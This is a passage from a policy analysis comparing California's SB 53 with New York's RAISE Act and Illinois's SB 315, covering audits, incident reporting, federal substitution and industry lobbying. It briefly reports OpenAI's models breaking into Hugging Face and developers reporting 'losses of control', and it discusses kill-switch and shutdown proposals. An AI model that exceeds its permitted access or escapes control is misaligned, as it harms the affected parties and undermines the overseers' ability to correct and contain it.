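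Three months later, OpenAI published a separate framework for SB 53 that is less specific on this point. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to a model's capabilities and its release, and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. There is no evidence that the Midas complaint led OpenAI to write the document this way. But a similar complaint today would probably have to rely on the newer document, which would make the complaint harder to prove.

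If the attorney general had forced OpenAI to add the disputed safeguards, OpenAI would probably have added them for all users, not just those in California, because they concern how the model behaves. No such case has succeeded so far, but one would be the clearest proof that SB 53 governs conduct nationwide.

### Newsom's order and the plan for a stronger law

California's first response to the break-in was to improve its own defences, through measures that did not apply to AI developers. On 10 August, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (Governor of California, 2026) described plans to use AI to find weaknesses in state systems and to appoint an AI cybersecurity officer in every state agency.

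The governor went further on 18 September. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws. It had to consider at least four ideas:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits
- having such organisations verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
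- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those that developers had recently reported

The order changed none of SB 53's duties. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. It also set deadlines for the voluntary auditing system he had just signed into law, including a May 2027 deadline for the application rules for auditing organisations.

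The state's recommendations, released on 18 November, went beyond the four ideas in the order. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), they call for mandatory baseline safety standards, independent testing during training as well as before and after release, and wider incident reporting. Under the plan, the state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Newsom asked Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum standard.

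A Carnegie Endowment report published eight days earlier focuses more on making the existing law work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues emphasise the choices California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incoming incident reports. The July break-in fits poorly with their argument that SB 53 generates evidence for better laws, because the year's most useful evidence came from the victim and from voluntary disclosure. But the break-in did lead to specific proposals for amending the law within a few months, which is roughly how they hope the process will work.

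The later careers of the report's contributors also show how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since joined the emergency office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves can give both sides useful knowledge, but California will need people without ties to the developers to judge their frameworks.

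Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the outcome depends largely on his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has called the recommendations a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wolffe (2026) reported on 1 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned another order the following week to help agencies prepare for them. The bills could take effect immediately if the legislature passed them in a special session.

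These proposals would test the California effect much harder than SB 53 has. The state would set minimum standards itself, so developers could no longer delete promises that were expensive to keep. Audits and limits on training would be difficult to confine to California because they would apply to the development of a model that people use everywhere. But a developer ordered to shut down a released model could block Californian users and keep serving everyone else, unless the law required it to switch the model off altogether.

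## Why New York and Illinois passed their own laws

New York and Illinois passed their own frontier AI laws, which suggests that SB 53 did not give people in every state what they wanted from such a law. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of their text repeats California's, so developers will publish few documents beyond those they already post. The two states mainly gained the right to receive confidential reports and to sue. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, which California considered and dropped.

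New York's decision to pass its own law is only weak evidence that SB 53 fell short, because its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul could then have vetoed the act as redundant, but she signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. Her approval memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentions a new state office to receive incident reports.

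Illinois is a better test because SB 53 had been in force for six months when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. But a governor can want a law for the credit as well as for its effects, and Pritzker presented Illinois as a "national leader" in AI guardrails, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The contents of the two laws are therefore more informative than the fact that they passed.

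### What the later states copied

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, defines frontier models, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in almost the same words as SB 53. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws require a developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects.

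This is de jure spread, but California's model also made New York's law milder. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act, unlike earlier versions, has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections. Its fines are also lower, although it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 gave Hochul a weaker text to settle on. Without it, she might have signed a stronger bill or vetoed the bill.

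New York and Illinois also copied SB 53's narrow list of reportable incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would be as hard to classify as a reportable incident under their laws as under California's. A shorter reporting deadline makes no difference if the developer doesn't have to report the incident.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
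| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general |
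| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

Joseph Dunne, a research professor at George Washington University, writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that the three states' laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois the audit. The shared wording fits that account, but it would also appear if each state had started from the previous state's text. The laws also overlap more than Dunne suggests, since all three require frameworks and incident reports.

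### What the later laws add

From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a statement that names the company, its main owners and its contacts. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such register. The companies must also pay the cost of administering each law. The penalty for ignoring the filing duties is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees, which makes them a weak condition of access to the market.

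New York's new office can write regulations, including additional requirements to report or publish safety information, such as follow-up information after an incident, so the state could tighten its disclosure rules without another vote in the legislature. The act also covers only models with some connection to New York. This avoids much of the constitutional doubt about SB 53, which has no provision on location.

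New York and Illinois can also enforce their own laws when California does nothing. All three states' laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the attorney general brings the case in each state. Once the Illinois framework duty begins, a single breach could cost a developer up to $3 million across the three states, and a repeat up to $7 million. These sums are small for the largest developers, so it matters more that a company can no longer count on one attorney general's reluctance to sue. If California repealed SB 53, New York and Illinois would keep nearly identical duties in force.

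California's law remains stronger on whistleblowers. New York's final act does not protect them. Illinois forbids retaliation against covered employees and lets them use the attorney general's workplace hotline. But its act creates no private right to sue, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

#### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, large developers must have a third party check every year whether they have followed the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

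The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including passages that the developer redacted from its public documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive files on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

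The audit requirement fills one of the largest gaps in SB 53, which has no routine check on whether developers follow their own frameworks. If an auditor found that a developer had violated its framework, California's attorney general could read the published report and sue over the same violation under SB 53. That would work only if the developer used one framework for both states, but it would have little reason to write two.

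The audit checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The auditor has to decide only whether the developer "substantially complied". The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Audits may encourage developers to make vaguer promises, since an auditor will struggle to show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

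Illinois adopted an audit requirement after California and New York had dropped similar ones from their bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's drafters dropped theirs after fierce opposition. Michigan has a bill that would require audits, but CSIS did not think it was close to passing.

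### Why the strictest provision sets the national rule

When several states regulate the same few developers, companies tend to follow the strictest rule on each subject. A developer that meets a 72-hour deadline, for example, also meets a 15-day one. The result is the kind of combined standard Bradford described, which from 2028 will include California's right for employees to sue, New York's power to add disclosure rules and Illinois's audit requirement.

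Incident reports show that the principle has limits. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that a reportable incident has occurred. It must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March, but to California only by 16 March. The developer could easily send the reports on different days, but it would gain little, since it has to establish the basic facts for New York anyway, and New York's office may pass reports to other governments. California will probably receive its report early because of the other states' deadline.

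The audit is harder to limit to one state. The developer has the same safety staff and internal controls for every state, so an auditor who examines them for Illinois is also examining the ones that serve the rest of the country. Anyone in Ohio can read the published summary. If the audit leads the company to fix a lapse in how it guards model weights, customers in every state benefit.

An essay published by the Yale Journal on Regulation objects to state laws because developers cannot afford to train a separate model for each state. That objection is convincing against a rule that dictates how developers train models, but none of the three existing laws does this. A New York bill from May 2026 comes closer, because it would require the state's new office to set minimum standards for frameworks. The bill was in committee that month, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026).

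### Could a developer leave Illinois?

Market size is central to both Vogel's and Bradford's theories, which makes Illinois an unlikely state to set a national rule. California produces 14.5 per cent of American GDP, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*. Illinois has less than 4 per cent of the country's population. A company that dislikes an Illinois rule can threaten to leave at much lower cost than it could in California.

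Whether the threat is credible depends on how much the rule costs. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in annual US revenue and a 20 per cent profit margin before compliance costs, with 4 per cent of its business in Illinois and 12 per cent in California. Each year, it would lose $80 million in profit by leaving Illinois or $240 million by leaving California. If either state required an audit that cost $5 million, the company would stay and comply. If the rule instead required a safeguard that cost $150 million a year and could not be confined to one state, the company would do better to leave if Illinois imposed it, but would stay if California did.

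Smaller developers could make the threat more easily. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, with the same profit margin and all its sales in the United States, would make a profit of about $4 million in Illinois, which is less than a $5 million audit would cost.

A developer that withdrew from Illinois could also lose business in other states. An insurer with offices in Chicago and Dallas wants one AI system for all its staff, so the developer could lose its business in Texas as well. Withdrawal also might not end the developer's duties. The Illinois filing requirement applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate models in the state, but the audit requirement has no such condition. A court would probably still look for some connection with Illinois.

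Companies have responded to an earlier Illinois law both by restricting products in that state and by changing their practices nationwide. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue if they don't. Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognises faces, in Illinois, and Google does not offer face recognition on its Nest cameras there. But in 2022 Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, settled a lawsuit under the act by agreeing not to sell access to most private businesses anywhere in the country. It also agreed not to supply the police for five years, but only in Illinois.

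Sony and Google could withhold a product or switch off a feature by location. A developer cannot limit an audit of the whole company to one state, so the audit requirement is more likely to have a national effect than the face-recognition rules were. Nobody can see how developers respond to the requirement until it begins in 2028.

California's size therefore explains less of SB 53's influence than the term "California effect" suggests. When compliance costs almost nothing per customer, a state needs only enough business to make it worthwhile for developers to stay. If Illinois had passed SB 53 first, the large developers would probably have published much the same documents. Size becomes important for expensive rules, such as the minimum standards and shutdown powers that California is now considering.

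### Federal rules as a substitute

All three states let developers satisfy some duties by following a federal rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the procedure. The state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirement. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule. If it does, it has met the state requirement, and if it breaks the federal rule, it violates state law. A state could therefore penalise a company for breaching a federal standard even if federal officials took no action.

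The clauses differ in what they cover. California's and New York's apply only to incident reports. A developer that chose the federal route could stop reporting to California, but it would still have to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it reported to the federal government.

Illinois's clause extends to frameworks and audits, but its conditions are stricter. A federal rule qualifies only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If Congress enacted a copy of SB 53, which has no audit requirement, the clause would not release developers from any Illinois duty.

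Morrison Foerster suggests that these clauses may also protect the state laws in court. Even when Congress does not mention state law, judges sometimes conclude that a federal statute displaces it, for example because a company cannot follow both. Such a conflict is harder to argue if the state accepts compliance with the federal rule. The clauses would not help against a federal law that expressly overrides state laws, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would.

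Illinois's SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot add its own requirements. Supporters of federal preemption also argue for uniformity, but at the national level, where it would keep states like Illinois from setting their own rules.

### What the companies want

The large developers disagree about state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and had already published a proposed transparency framework for state, federal or international legislators to use. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, including Anthropic's proposal, and found that the proposal had much in common with the state bills. But it did not require developers to protect models from theft or unauthorised access, while all three state laws require developers' frameworks to cover the security of model weights.

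OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was calling the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". The idea seems to be that states can pass matching laws first and Congress can adopt the result later.

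At the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm a16z were backing super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to support a national framework that would override state rules. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a rival group that supports AI regulation. Brockman's money is his own, so it does not prove what OpenAI wants as a company, but his political spending is hard to separate entirely from the company's position.

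The more charitable explanation is that companies want one workable rule. In October 2025 Downey and Sepe, of a technology trade association, warned that differences between California and New York could create "a medley of compliance burdens". New York's amendments then removed many of those differences. If companies mainly feared inconsistency, that would explain why they became more comfortable with state laws as the texts converged, and why they would still prefer a single federal law, with one office to receive reports and one authority to interpret the rules.

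Critics suspect that companies want to lock in a mild rule before legislators can agree on a stronger one. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. A federal ceiling would then stop states from going beyond those modest laws.

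The history of the audit provision favours the critics. When California and New York were considering audits in 2025, no state required them, so one state's audit requirement would not have conflicted with any other state's rule. A company that objected only to inconsistent laws had little reason to oppose it. Companies could have objected on other grounds, such as the cost, the risk of leaks and the shortage of qualified auditors, but those objections would apply equally to a uniform national audit.

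OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 fits the critics' account less well, because a stronger law would add to the company's own duties. Stan reconciles the company's positions by arguing that it always wants to help write the rules, in whichever legislature. That is plausible, and it would explain why OpenAI could support a stricter law after a damaging incident while its president paid for a campaign to override state laws.

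Investors have different interests. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the investment firm a16z, argues that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. This would leave little room for SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it, because they regulate how companies develop models. Most start-ups are far below the revenue threshold for the heavier duties, but an investor may reasonably worry that states will lower the threshold or that its companies will grow past it.

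Companies that oppose the Illinois audit requirement have until January 2028 to persuade Congress to override SB 315 or Illinois to change it. Otherwise, every large frontier developer that does business in Illinois will have to hire an auditor.
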